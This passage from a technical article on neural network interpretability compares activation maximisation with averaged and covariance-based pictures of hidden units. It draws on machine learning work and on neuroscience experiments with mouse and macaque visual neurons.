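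Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall make a similar distinction for nerve cells, between reconstructing a stimulus from spikes and finding what triggers the spikes. They point out that the best reconstruction must depend on the set of stimuli, whereas the triggering filter of a simple cell depends only on the cell. In a trained network, a unit's filter is independent of the set of inputs only once the weights are frozen. If the heartbeat reached the second channel at twice the strength, so that x₂ = 2d, training would produce the filter (1, −0.5), and the maximising input would change even though the signal had not.

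Converting filters to patterns is now routine in brain research. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which uses magnetic recordings of brain activity, does this because the raw weights can highlight regions with no relevant signal. It then discards the signs of the patterns, since these can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the researcher labels the classes. The signs can be kept for a hidden unit, because "on" has a definite meaning and a bright area in the average input is brighter than usual when the unit is on.

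### Patterns inside deep networks

Hidden units above the first layer take their inputs from other hidden units, whose activations are also correlated. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, tested whether the difference between filter and pattern matters for these units too. They used VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier, and treated the activations in the layer below each unit as that unit's input x.

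Their test asks how much of a unit's output y a given direction accounts for. The steps are:

1. Choose a direction u and scale it so that w·u = 1.
2. Estimate the signal in each input as u y, and subtract it from x.
3. Find the linear combination of the remainder that best predicts y.
4. Score the direction as 1 minus the correlation between that prediction and y.

If u is the right direction, the remainder contains nothing that helps to predict y linearly, and the score is 1. Infinitely many vectors satisfy w·u = 1, so that requirement alone doesn't determine the right direction. The researchers computed the patterns on half of the ImageNet training images, fitted the predictions on the other half, and computed all the scores on 50,000 new images.

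In the first layer, the weights themselves did reasonably well, so filters and patterns are similar there. In higher layers the weights scored little better than random directions, while the pattern cov(x, y)/var(y) scored much better throughout. The pattern was still not good enough in the final, fully connected layers. Kindermans and colleagues blame the ReLU. Since it turns every negative y into 0, the weights only need to cancel distractors among inputs with positive y, and the distractors in those inputs may differ from the rest. They therefore compute one pattern for positive y and another for negative y. If y has mean zero, the positive one is

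a₊ = E₊[x y] / E₊[y²],

where E₊ is the average over inputs with y > 0. In the example with x₂ = x₁² − 1 and w = (1, 0), the ordinary pattern is (1, 0), but a₊ is (1, 0.80). Among the inputs that activate the unit, x₂ does rise with the activation, and the ordinary pattern misses this because x₂ also rises when x₁ is very negative.

The PatternNet method uses these patterns to make pictures. It works backwards from a chosen unit to the pixels, as in computing a gradient, but uses a₊ in place of the weights at each layer. The result shows what the unit detected in one image, so it is not a conditional expected input.

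A second experiment in the same work shows that patterns don't always do better than weights. The researchers used the weights and patterns together to score each 9 × 9 patch of an image by its contribution to the predicted class, then replaced the highest-scoring patches with flat colour, one at a time. The network's confidence fell fastest by far with the two-part patterns. It fell more slowly with the ordinary patterns than with plain weights, although the ordinary patterns had scored much better than the weights on individual units.

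### Can training bring the two together?

A filter differs from a pattern because it has to cancel distractors. Kindermans and colleagues consider the case with no distractors, only independent noise of equal strength in every input. No choice of direction can cancel such noise, and its effect on the output grows with the length of w, so the best filter is the shortest w that satisfies w·a = 1. That w points along a, so the filter and the pattern have the same direction.

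A classifier comes close to this situation in neural collapse, a state in which all examples of a class produce nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer and the class means are evenly spread out. The output weights then have almost no variation within classes to cancel. If training also penalises large weights, each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean, measured from the mean of all classes. For an output unit, the average and the maximising direction then agree, but only in terms of last-layer activations. The agreement doesn't carry over to pixels, because very different images can produce the same activations, and it doesn't extend to the hidden units below.

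Training can also work on the pixels directly. In robust training, an adversary changes each training input slightly to make the network's error as large as possible, and the network learns to classify the changed inputs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, work out the effect for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ* within each class. Standard training leads to the filter w = Σ*⁻¹μ. Robust training learns the same means, but it replaces Σ* with

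Σ_r = ½Σ* + (1/λ) I + √(Σ*/λ + Σ*²/4),

where I is the identity matrix and λ falls as the adversary's allowance grows. The new matrix is a blend of the old one and the identity, so the filter Σ_r⁻¹μ gives less weight to low-variance inputs.

For example, suppose the two inputs have variances of 1 and 0.04 within each class, and μ = (1, 0.2). The unit is on when w·x > 0. With λ = 20, which allows changes of typical length about 0.15, Σ_r raises the smaller variance from 0.04 to 0.12 and the larger one only from 1 to 1.10. The last row of the table is a limiting case in which Σ_r is a multiple of the identity.

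| Training | Filter | Angle between filter and average input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (1, 5) | 67° | 92% |
| Robust, λ = 20 | (0.91, 1.68) | 52° | 90% |
| Limiting case | (1, 0.2) | 4° | 85% |

The average barely changes and stays within about 4 degrees of μ. The filter turns towards the average instead, which reduces accuracy. A small gap between them remains even in the limiting case, because the inputs are still correlated with the filter's output, as determined by Σ*.

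Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version that is weaker than this example may suggest. It compares the filter with the line between the class means, not with the average of the inputs that switch the unit on. It says only that the largest possible angle, over all choices of μ, is smaller after robust training. It also covers only small enough perturbations, and a slightly relaxed form of the problem that approaches the original as the number of inputs grows. (The two-input figures are therefore only an illustration.)

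Adding Σ⁻¹ to the search and training robustly both reduce the disagreement. Robust training changes the unit itself, while adding Σ⁻¹ changes only the picture and leaves the unit's filter as it was. Ilyas and colleagues object to image priors because changing only the picture can hide features that the network uses.

The experiments in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" suggest that features people can't see help networks classify images. The researchers altered each CIFAR-10 image imperceptibly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, every new label looks wrong. In one version, the new label always followed from the old one (for instance, every dog might become a cat), so anything a person could see in the images pointed to the wrong answer. A new network trained only on these images still classified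 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. With randomly chosen labels it reached 63.3%, although visible features may have contributed a little. So at least some of the faint, noise-like patterns that raise a unit's activation carry real information about the data, and a search that returns them is not necessarily failing.

In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and used gradient descent to adjust its pixels, much as activation maximisation uses gradient ascent, until the last hidden layer had nearly the same activations as it did for a target image. The result resembled the target when the network was robust, but tended to look more like the starting image when the network was standard. This is encouraging for activation maximisation in robust networks, though the experiment matched a whole layer at once, and a single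 unit constrains the image much less.

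## What happens when a unit responds to several different patterns?

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1 in every pixel, and a unit is on whenever the first pixel, x₁, is above 1 or below −1. Bright and dark values of x₁ turn the unit on equally often, so they cancel when we average the inputs that turn it on. The average is a blank grey image, which leaves the unit off.

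Activation maximisation needs a gradient to follow, so this example uses a unit whose activation is |x₁|. The gradient points towards brighter values if x₁ starts above zero and towards darker values if it starts below, so each search finds only one of the two patterns, a bright pixel or a dark pixel. The conditional expected input shows neither pattern because it averages them.

The spread of the selected noise images still contains the missing information. The variance of x₁ is 2.53 among the images that switch the unit on and 1 among all the images. The table compares this unit with three others.

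| The unit is on when | Mean of x₁ | Variance of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ is above 1 | 1.53 | 0.20 |
| x₁ is above 1 or below −1 | 0 | 2.53 |
| x₁ is between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| a coin lands heads | 0 | 1 |

The last three units have the same blank average, although one responds less to the blank image than to other images, one responds more to it, and one responds the same way to every input. We can distinguish them by their variances.

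### Spike-triggered covariance

In a real network, the relevant direction is rarely a single pixel, and nobody knows it in advance. Neuroscientists find it with spike-triggered covariance, which compares the variances in every direction at once. *Features and dimensions*, a study of how flies detect motion, uses this method to count how many directions a cell depends on, and credits the earliest use of such covariance matrices to Bryant and Segundo's work on nerve cells.

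For a hidden unit, the steps are:

1. Feed the unit Gaussian noise, keep the n images that switch it on, and compute their average, m.
2. If m isn't blank, remove the component along m from every image, since the average has already revealed that direction. Schwartz and colleagues do this to make the remaining directions easier to interpret.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of the selected images, C = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ, with m now the mean of whatever remains, and subtract the covariance matrix of all the images.
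4. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the difference. The variance of the selected images along a direction u of length 1 is uᵀCu, and the eigenvectors include the directions in which selection changes the variance most.
5. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are further from zero than chance would explain.

For the unit that responds to bright and dark pixels, the difference matrix has 1.53 in its first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, so its only nonzero eigenvalue is 1.53, with an eigenvector along the x₁ axis. A positive eigenvalue means that inputs far from average in either direction along its eigenvector tend to switch the unit on, while a negative eigenvalue means that they tend to switch it off.

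The method needs the whole covariance matrix because a pattern may not show up in the variances of individual pixels. For example, suppose a unit is on when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. The average input is blank and each pixel's variance is still 1, but the covariance between the two pixels rises from 0 to 0.64. The change in the covariance matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.64, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue −0.64. The unit therefore tends to be on when the pixels are bright or dark together and off when they differ.

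Different directions in Gaussian noise are independent, so selecting images by one direction leaves the variance in the others unchanged. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall explain that a cell that depends on only a few weighted sums of the stimulus therefore produces correspondingly few outstanding eigenvalues, and that the eigenvectors span the same space as the cell's filters. In a simulation in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), a unit responded equally to each image and its negative. The correlation with the unit's true filter was 0.061 for the average and 0.989 for the leading covariance direction.

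Radially symmetric noise is enough for analysing the average input but not the covariance. Suppose there are two pixels and every input has length √2, so each pixel again has variance 1. Consider a unit that is on when x₁ is above 1 or below −1. Among the inputs that turn it on, x₂ has a variance of only 0.36, because the fixed length means x₂ must be small when x₁ is large in magnitude. The covariance analysis would wrongly suggest that x₂ suppresses the unit, even though the unit's response is computed from x₁ alone.

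When the inputs are correlated and Gaussian, the eigenvectors need the same correction as the average, so *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* multiplies them by the inverse of the input covariance matrix. Strong correlations can still hide a direction that affects the unit's response. In a simulation in *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli*, no eigenvalue was significant, although the change in variance along the true filter was large enough to detect if one knew which direction to test. Sampling error in a variance grows with the variance, so random fluctuations in a high-variance direction can exceed a real change in a low-variance one.

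Photographs are not Gaussian, and *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* concludes that spike-triggered covariance cannot find the relevant directions from them. Samengo and Gollisch extend the method beyond Gaussian stimuli by using the symmetries of the stimulus distribution, but a collection of photographs has few exact symmetries.

### A direction is not a pattern

Complex cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes at a particular angle, wherever the light and dark bands fall. The standard description, the energy model, squares the outputs of two striped filters offset by a quarter of a cycle and adds them. Since a stimulus and its negative produce the same response, the model predicts that the average of the stimuli that trigger a response is blank. Because it has two filters, it also predicts that the covariance of those stimuli differs from that of all the stimuli shown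 in exactly two directions.

Touryan, Lau and Dan (2002), in *Isolation of Relevant Visual Features from Random Stimuli for Cortical Complex Cells*, looked for such directions by showing cats random bars. Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, did the same for 59 cells in macaques and found more directions than the energy model predicts. One typical complex cell had a weak average, two strong excitatory directions, five weaker excitatory ones and seven suppressive ones. To check that the extra directions were real, the researchers turned the directions into films and showed them to the animals. One cell responded robustly to its sixth direction, for which the energy model predicted only a weak response.

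Rust and colleagues caution that these pictures are not the cell's actual filters. Any set of independent mixtures of them describes the cell equally well if we adjust the rule for combining their outputs. In the energy model, for instance, the two eigenvalues are equal, so the analysis could return any two stripe patterns a quarter cycle apart.

The covariance doesn't give the number of peaks either. Suppose a unit responds to three patterns spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. The average is blank, and the variance rises equally in every direction within the plane. The same is true of an energy model, which responds to a whole ring of patterns in the plane. To tell the two units apart, one has to measure their responses at different points in the plane.

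The method also needs many images. Rust and colleagues included only cells with at least 50 spikes for each stimulus dimension. For a hidden unit with 784 inputs, the same rule would require 39,200 selected images, which means generating about 124,000 noise images if the unit is on 32% of the time. For a 224 × 224 colour image, it would require 7.5 million selected images, and the covariance matrix would have about 23 billion entries. The method is therefore most practical for units that receive input from a small window of the image.

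### Larger patches and blurred averages

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues reported that both ways of picturing a unit failed on larger images. Activation maximisation no longer converged on 20 × 20 patches of photographs. When the researchers clamped a unit on and sampled from the network, the samples fell into many different groups, and their average was no longer interpretable.

Erhan and colleagues report no measurements that distinguish the possible causes. A unit may respond to many patterns, in which case both methods should fail. But even if the unit has a single preferred pattern, a search through 400 pixels can get stuck more easily than one through the 144 pixels of the smaller patches.

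They suggest three ways to summarise several maxima: average them, keep the one with the highest activation, or show them all. For the bright-or-dark unit, averaging the maxima gives a blank image again, and keeping the highest leaves out one of two equally good answers. Showing them all avoids both problems if the searches have found every maximum.

When real images vary, their average is blurred rather than blank. This happens with some Neuron Features, which are averages of image crops. Rafegas and colleagues speculate that a unit with a sharp average may represent one specific thing, while a unit with a blurred average may belong to a group of units that represent something jointly.

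Blur alone is weak evidence for that idea. A pixel can vary among the selected crops because the unit responds to several patterns, because it responds to one pattern in shifting positions, or because it ignores the pixel. Comparing each pixel's variance among the selected crops with its variance among all crops would distinguish some of these cases. As in the table above, a similar variance suggests that the unit ignores the pixel, and a higher one suggests that it responds to opposite extremes. Rafegas and colleagues compute the standard deviation of each pixel among the selected crops, but they use it to measure how selective a unit is for colour.

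### What repeated random starts can show

The maximum that a search reaches depends on its starting image. If 10% of random starts lead to a particular maximum, nine independent searches will all miss it with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. Erhan and colleagues ran nine searches per unit. When all nine agree, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than about 28% of starts lead elsewhere. To have a 95% chance of finding a maximum that 1% of starts lead to, one needs 299 searches.

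Even that calculation applies only to the kind of random start the researcher chose. Suppose a unit responds to |w·x|, where w has 784 weights of equal size, 431 of them positive and 353 negative. If every pixel starts at a random value between 0 and 1, as in the 2009 procedure, the slight majority of positive weights makes w·x positive in all but about one start in a million. Almost all the searches would then end at the same image, and the researcher would miss the unit's equally strong response to the negative of that image. If the starting values were instead random and symmetric around zero, the searches would reach each image about half the time.

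A maximum can also have a large catchment without matching a common pattern, because random static may lie closer to it for reasons unrelated to the data. Searches can give different pictures even when the unit doesn't have separate peaks, because some searches may have stopped early, or all the pictures may lie on one continuous ridge of high activation, as they do for the energy model.

### Grouping the examples before averaging

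Sorting the images before averaging can separate patterns that a single average would mix. If the noise images that activate the bright-or-dark unit are grouped by the sign of x₁, the two group averages have x₁ at 1.53 and −1.53, and searches starting from them find both maxima. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, developed a version of this method for image classifiers. They maximise the usual objective, a(x) − R(x), with total variation and jitter as regularisers, but choose the starting images differently.

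For a hidden unit, they proceed as follows:

1. Take the 1,000 images or crops that activate the unit most, out of 50,000.
2. Describe each by the activations of all the units at the same position in the unit's layer.
3. Reduce each description to 50 numbers, then use t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, to lay the images out on a two-dimensional map.
4. Divide the map into k groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres.
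5. Average the 15 images nearest each centre and start a search from each average.

Nguyen and colleagues call each group a facet. In an eight-layer classifier similar to AlexNet, units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the pictures differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they differed in the number and kind of objects. One unit in the sixth layer gave pictures that seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver. Its 15 top-activating images also included whales and sharks, so they suggest that it might respond to "something underwater".

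Searches that started from a blend of two images, each from a different group, usually produced a result that belonged to one group or the other, and rarely a mixture. This fits the idea that an average of different patterns can fall between two maxima, but it also shows that such an average can be a useful starting point.

The number of pictures is weak evidence of how many patterns a unit responds to. The researcher sets k by hand, and k-means returns ten groups when k is ten, even for a unit with one preferred pattern. The grouping also uses the activations of the whole layer, so it can separate images by a difference that doesn't affect the unit. In one case, searches that started from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended at something like a yellow dog. In another, for the "bell pepper" output, searches that started from stuffed or cut-open peppers produced whole ones. Nguyen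 and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned to associate the stuffing with the class, or that more starting points may lead to whole peppers because they are more common.

Parts of the starting average can also remain in the result. If a pixel has no effect on a unit, its gradient is zero, and it keeps its starting value unless the regulariser changes it. Nguyen and colleagues note that the averages bias the search towards a group's overall colours. The natural backgrounds in their pictures may therefore come partly from the dataset.

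### Searching for a varied batch

One can also look for variety without a dataset of examples, by searching for several inputs together. Cadena, Weis and colleagues, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, start from n images of white noise and maximise

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term rewards activation, and the second rewards resemblance to natural images, as measured by a generative model P. The last term is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, computed from the activations they cause in the preceding layer. Rewarding this distance spreads the batch across the patterns that activate the unit.

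The average distance would not ensure this. Suppose six striped images differ only in phase. If three have one phase and three have the opposite phase, the average difference between pairs is 108 degrees, the same as for six evenly spaced phases. The smallest difference is 0 degrees in the clumped batch and 60 degrees in the even one.

Raising λ makes the images more varied but eventually lowers the activation. Cadena and colleagues try a range of values and, for network units, keep the largest λ at which the average activation stays above 90% of the maximum. They chose this threshold by looking at the images, so the variety they report depends partly on that judgement.

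The first test of the method used a model complex cell made from several simpler units with different preferred phases. The cell's response stays above 80% of its maximum at every phase, but it has a single highest point. Without the distance term, four of six searches ended at the same image, which would suggest that the cell preferred one phase. With a suitable λ and a threshold of 80%, the six images had evenly spaced phases. Random starts alone found the highest point but missed the cell's most distinctive property, its strong response at every phase, so counting peaks is not always the right way to measure how many patterns a unit responds to.

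The main experiment used VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier. In one of its early layers, the distance term at least doubled the smallest distance between images, and for some units increased it up to a hundredfold, while reducing activation by no more than 10%. A network with the same architecture and random weights allowed much less variety, so the units' tolerance of variation came from training. Some units responded to a texture wherever its lines fell, while others responded to a shape at a fixed position but tolerated small deformations.

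Cadena and colleagues also averaged every pair of these images in a batch of six, rescaled the results to the original length, and fed them back to the network. For the units that detect shapes, the averages still produced high activations. For the units that detect textures, the activation dropped substantially, because the average of two grids with different positions is no longer a clear grid. This is direct evidence that averaging can destroy the pattern a hidden unit detects. But a unit can respond strongly to averages of pairs even when the overall average is meaningless. For example, a complex cell responds well to most averages of two phases, but the average over all phases is blank.

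The result also depends on the network. The early layers of ResNet50, trained on the same photographs, had far fewer units that responded to a texture regardless of its position.

### Averaging around one image at a time

A local average avoids cancellation by keeping the inputs close together. Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, flashed photographs at the retinas of mice and axolotls, a kind of salamander. They added a different faint checkerboard δᵢ to the same photograph each time, counted the spikes rᵢ, and computed

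Σ rᵢ δᵢ / Σ rᵢ.

Like other noise averages, this one estimates the slope of the unit's response, but only around one photograph. If the response is |x₁|, the local average is positive around an image with x₁ = 2 and negative around one with x₁ = −2, and the two would cancel in a global average.

About 14% of the mouse cells and 17% of the axolotl cells reversed their preference between photographs, responding more to an increase in light in one and more to a decrease in another. These figures are probably too low, because each retina was tested with only four to eight reference photographs. A small convolutional network that Goldin and colleagues fitted to the cells predicted reversals in 54% of the modelled mouse cells and 66% of the modelled axolotl cells across 2,910 photographs.

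The reversing cells that responded about equally to light coming on and going off still had ordinary spike-triggered averages, with a clear preference for light or dark. An unequal response to two opposite patterns can produce such an average. If a unit responds at full strength when x₁ is above 1 and at half strength when x₁ is below −1, its average has x₁ = 0.51. That average looks like a faint preference for brightness and does not show the response to darkness.

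For the reversing cells, Goldin and colleagues plotted the fitted network's local averages as arrows, one for each photograph. The arrows pointed outwards from a central point, so the response rose when bright images became brighter and dark images became darker. A simple formula for local contrast, the squared difference between each pixel and a reference grey, explained 79% of the variation in the fitted network's responses for mice and 78% for axolotls. Although no single image shows it, the cells seem to respond consistently to contrast.

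In an artificial network, one can compute each arrow exactly, without noise or repeated measurements, by taking the gradient at the chosen image. This gradient is also the direction of the first step that activation maximisation would take from that image. Random starts show only where the search goes from static, so arrows from different photographs add the directions it would first take from realistic inputs.

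## What was found when both methods were applied to the same units?

Erhan and colleagues tested their argument by running both methods on the same hidden units. Later comparisons mostly involved nerve cells, because researchers can show an animal a picture and measure how strongly a cell responds. The 2009 experiment compared the maximising input with an average of samples from the network. The mouse experiments compared it mainly with a fitted linear filter, and the monkey experiments compared it with the photographs that activated a cell most.

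### Digits and parts of digits

Erhan and colleagues used two datasets. One had 2.5 million handwritten digits, which other researchers had made by randomly deforming MNIST digits. The other had 100,000 patches of photographs, each 12 × 12 pixels. On each dataset they trained a deep belief network and a stack of denoising autoencoders, both with three hidden layers. Only the deep belief networks can generate samples to average, so the comparison is limited to them. It covers 36 second-layer units from the one trained on digits and 144 from the one trained on patches.

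Most of the nine random starts per unit led to roughly the same pattern and similar final activations. This surprised the researchers, since a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the input. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or these functions tend to have one dominant peak. The examples shown are third-layer units from the autoencoders, for which they could not compute an average input.

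Zeiler and Fergus later objected that this search needs a carefully chosen start and gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the activation unchanged. The first objection doesn't necessarily contradict the 2009 result, because Zeiler and Fergus worked with full-sized photographs, and the 2009 search had already stopped giving a single answer on 20 × 20 patches. They mention an existing remedy for the second problem, which is to measure how sharply the activation curves around the maximising input. Changing the input in the directions with the least curvature affects the activation least. But they argue that invariances in higher layers are too complicated for this approximation.

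In the digit network, the averages looked like one or two whole digits, while the maximising inputs were sharper and looked more like parts of digits. Erhan and colleagues suggest that the parts may be the more accurate picture of the unit. Clamping one unit leaves the others free, so the samples also include features those other units add.

Suppose a unit detects a horizontal bar at the top of the image and, when it is on, the digit is a 7 in 60% of cases and a 5 in the other 40%. The average input then has the bar at full brightness, the stem of the 7 at 60% and the curve of the 5 at 40%. Activation maximisation would add only the bar, because nothing else raises the activation. The average also reflects which digits tend to contain the bar. Erhan and colleagues therefore describe the methods as complementary. Someone looking at a maximising input has to work out which examples would fit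 the feature, while someone looking at samples has to work out which feature they share.

One would expect the two pictures of each unit to match more closely for photograph patches than for digits, because the samples for each unit resembled one another and the patches came from photographs that Bruno Olshausen and David Field had already whitened. But Erhan and colleagues judged all the pictures by eye, and they acknowledge that they had no objective measure for comparing them.

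They also tried multiplying the weights through, keeping only the 100 first-layer filters most strongly connected to each unit because that number gave the best-looking pictures. These pictures seemed to contain only parts of what activation maximisation found. The paper's comparison shows that many of the pictures share some features but differ in kind, which is weaker than the abstract's description of the results as consistent across the techniques.

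### Feeding a picture back in

One objective measure would be to rescale both pictures to the same length, feed them to the unit and compare the activations. No average can activate the unit more than the true maximising input of that length, so the comparison would show how far the average falls short. If the shortfall were small, the difference between the pictures would have little effect on the unit's activation.

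Borji and Lin did part of this test with their noise averages for the ten outputs of an MNIST network. When they fed each average back in, the network classified nine of the ten correctly but classified the average for 8 as a 2. A likely reason is that the network had classified most of the noise images as 8s, so their average was close to the average of all the noise, which is blank. For example, if 90% of the noise fell into one class, that class's average would differ from blank only a ninth as much as the average of the remaining images.

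Borji and Lin also tried weighting each noise image by the network's confidence and, separately, keeping only the confident classifications. Neither changed the averages much. This would be expected if each output behaved roughly like a single filter on noise, because the direction of a single filter's noise average doesn't depend on the threshold. The test shows that most of the averages activate the right output more than the other nine. Borji and Lin did not compute maximising inputs, so the test doesn't show how the averages compare with them.

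### Showing both pictures to a mouse

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, tested both kinds of picture on living neurons. Nobody can compute the gradient of a neuron's response directly, so they ran the search on a network fitted to the neuron. The procedure was as follows:

1. Show an awake mouse 5,000 photographs once each and another 100 photographs ten times each, while recording more than 2,000 neurons in its primary visual cortex (V1).
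2. Fit two models to the responses overnight. One is a convolutional network with three layers shared by all the neurons and a separate output for each. The other, a linear-nonlinear model, has the same architecture without the nonlinearities in the shared layers, so each predicted response depends on one weighted sum of the pixels.
3. Run the same regularised gradient ascent on both models, starting from noise. The convolutional network gives the maximising input. The linear-nonlinear model gives a smoothed picture of its filter, which neuroscientists call the linear receptive field.
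4. On the following days, show both pictures to the same neuron 20 times each, with equal average brightness and contrast.

The maximising inputs contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes, and different random starts gave similar results. The receptive fields were often slightly smaller and lacked the finest details, and some looked like Gabor filters. For some neurons the maximising input and the receptive field were strongly correlated, while for others they looked quite different.

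The table shows how the neurons responded, including to other images that Walker and colleagues tried in one of the five mice.

| Maximising input compared with | Neurons tested | Responded more to maximising input | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor pattern | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best masked photograph | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
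| Same photograph, unmasked | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

Of the 750 neurons, 10 showed a significant preference for the receptive field. About 19 would do so by chance if no neuron had a real preference, so these 10 are not evidence of a real preference for the receptive field. Another 512 neurons showed no significant preference either way. For these neurons, the two pictures may be almost equally effective, or 20 repetitions may be too few to detect a difference.

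Walker and colleagues started with neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted reasonably well. In each mouse, they then selected the 150 for which the convolutional network had the largest advantage over the linear-nonlinear model. This last step favours neurons for which the two pictures should differ. But requiring a good linear prediction excludes the most nonlinear neurons, for which the difference might be larger still. The proportions for V1 as a whole are therefore hard to infer.

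### Why the weaker stimulus was the better filter

Walker and colleagues then used both pictures as filters. They multiplied each picture pixel by pixel with each of 100 test photographs, summed the products, and checked how well the totals predicted the ranking of the neuron's real responses. The linear receptive field did better, although it excited the neuron less.

A unit with two inputs shows how both results can hold. Let its activation be

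a(x) = x₁(1 + x₂),

with inputs that are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The second input strengthens the effect of the first when it is positive and weakens it when it is negative. These cases are equally common, so x₂ has no effect on average, and the best linear filter is (1, 0). But a search for the best single input can make x₂ positive and exploit the strengthening. Here are the two pictures, both scaled to length 2.

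| Picture | Activation it causes | Correlation with activation when used as a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Linear filter, (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| Maximising input, (1.61, 1.19) | 3.5 | 0.57 |

The filter describes the response to all inputs with one fixed set of weights, whereas the maximising input describes a single point. In this example, the gradient (1 + x₂, x₁) varies with the input, and the filter is its average. Walker and colleagues checked for the same variation in their models by computing gradients at all the photographs. The gradients of the linear-nonlinear model must all lie along one line, but those of the convolutional network varied in several directions.

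With perfect fits, both results would follow almost directly from the definitions. The least-squares filter has the highest correlation with the response of any linear filter, and no image of the same contrast can activate the unit more than the true maximum. It was uncertain whether the maximum found in the convolutional network would also be effective in the animal, because Walker and colleagues had trained the network on photographs and its predictions might have been wrong for images as unusual as these.

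The pictures might also have differed only because the two models had learned different things. To test this, Walker and colleagues fitted a linear-nonlinear model to the convolutional network's predictions instead of the neurons' responses. The resulting receptive fields were virtually identical to the originals. The convolutional network therefore reproduces the neurons' linear behaviour, and its maximising inputs differ from the receptive fields because of its nonlinearities.

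They argue that standard models of V1, including the energy model, predict identical pictures from the two methods. That is true of a single-filter model, but an energy model's linear receptive field should be blank. The comparison with Gabor patterns is a better test of the energy model, whose best stimulus is a Gabor pattern. The maximising inputs excited 131 of 150 neurons more than the best Gabor pattern did, so these neurons depart from both the energy model and the single-filter model.

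The mouse experiment compared activation maximisation with a whitened average of the photographs that activated the neuron, and did not test the raw average. The linear receptive field came from fitting a linear-nonlinear model, which is a form of regression, so it approximates the whitened average. The match is inexact because photographs are not Gaussian and Walker and colleagues penalised rough weights. The raw average is blurrier and would presumably drive a nearly linear neuron even less than the linear receptive field does at the same contrast.

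### The best photograph against the maximising input

At the highest possible threshold, the conditional expected input is the single photograph in the dataset that activates the unit most. To find it, Walker and colleagues ran 5,000 new photographs through the convolutional network, each masked to show only the region covered by the neuron's maximising input. Although 5,000 is a small collection, the best masked photographs looked very similar to the maximising inputs. The maximising inputs still drove 114 of the 150 neurons more strongly than those photographs did.

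The network predicted that an average of 80 of the 5,000 photographs (1.6%) would reach half of the maximising input's activation, and that only two (0.04%) would reach three quarters. An average over the top 80 would therefore consist mostly of images that activate the neuron far less than the maximising input does. The most activating photograph can resemble the maximising input even when such an average doesn't.

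Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, repeated this test in a macaque. Neurons in V4, which is further along the visual pathway than V1, often respond to textures, curves and more complex shapes. For each neuron, they showed the animal the maximising input and the seven best crops from 5,000 photographs, with the crops matched to the maximising input in size, position and contrast. In each session they chose up to six of the neurons whose responses their model predicted best, and they tested 55 in total. Again the crops resembled the maximising inputs but caused weaker responses.

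Willeke and colleagues also found that the model predicted responses to ordinary photographs and to the maximising inputs and matched crops, taken together, equally well, with an average correlation of 0.61 in both cases. This is reassuring because a search can find inputs on which a network's behaviour is largely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. But the test included only the neurons that the model predicted best, so the result may not hold for the others.

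### Searching more than a million photographs

Five thousand photographs may be too few to include a really good one. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) used a collection about 250 times as large. They recorded 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while macaques viewed thousands of images, and fitted a digital twin to each neuron. They kept the 443 twins for V1 and 205 for V4 whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses to test images.

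The researchers searched for each twin's most and least activating images in two ways. They ran a gradient-based search from random noise for 256 steps, and they ran all 1,281,167 ImageNet training photographs through the twin and ranked them by activation. They scaled every image to the same norm within the receptive field, so neither method could produce more extreme activations by using higher contrast.

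The two methods agreed well in the examples shown. In V1, both produced edges and gratings at particular angles. In V4, both produced curved contours, textures and colour combinations, and, for some neurons, something like an eye. This analysis focused on neurons with graded responses, which respond to most images to some degree.

Karantzas and colleagues then passed the synthesised images, and images screened from 200,000 computer-rendered scenes, to independently trained models of the same neurons. Both the synthesised and the screened images ranked among the most activating of 200,000 matched images, and the least activating ones ranked near the bottom, so neither method had merely exploited a quirk of one model. The test is weaker evidence that the synthesised and screened images resemble each other. The top 1% of 200,000 images contains 2,000 images, which may have little in common,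 and the researchers did not measure how similar each synthesised image was to the screened ones.

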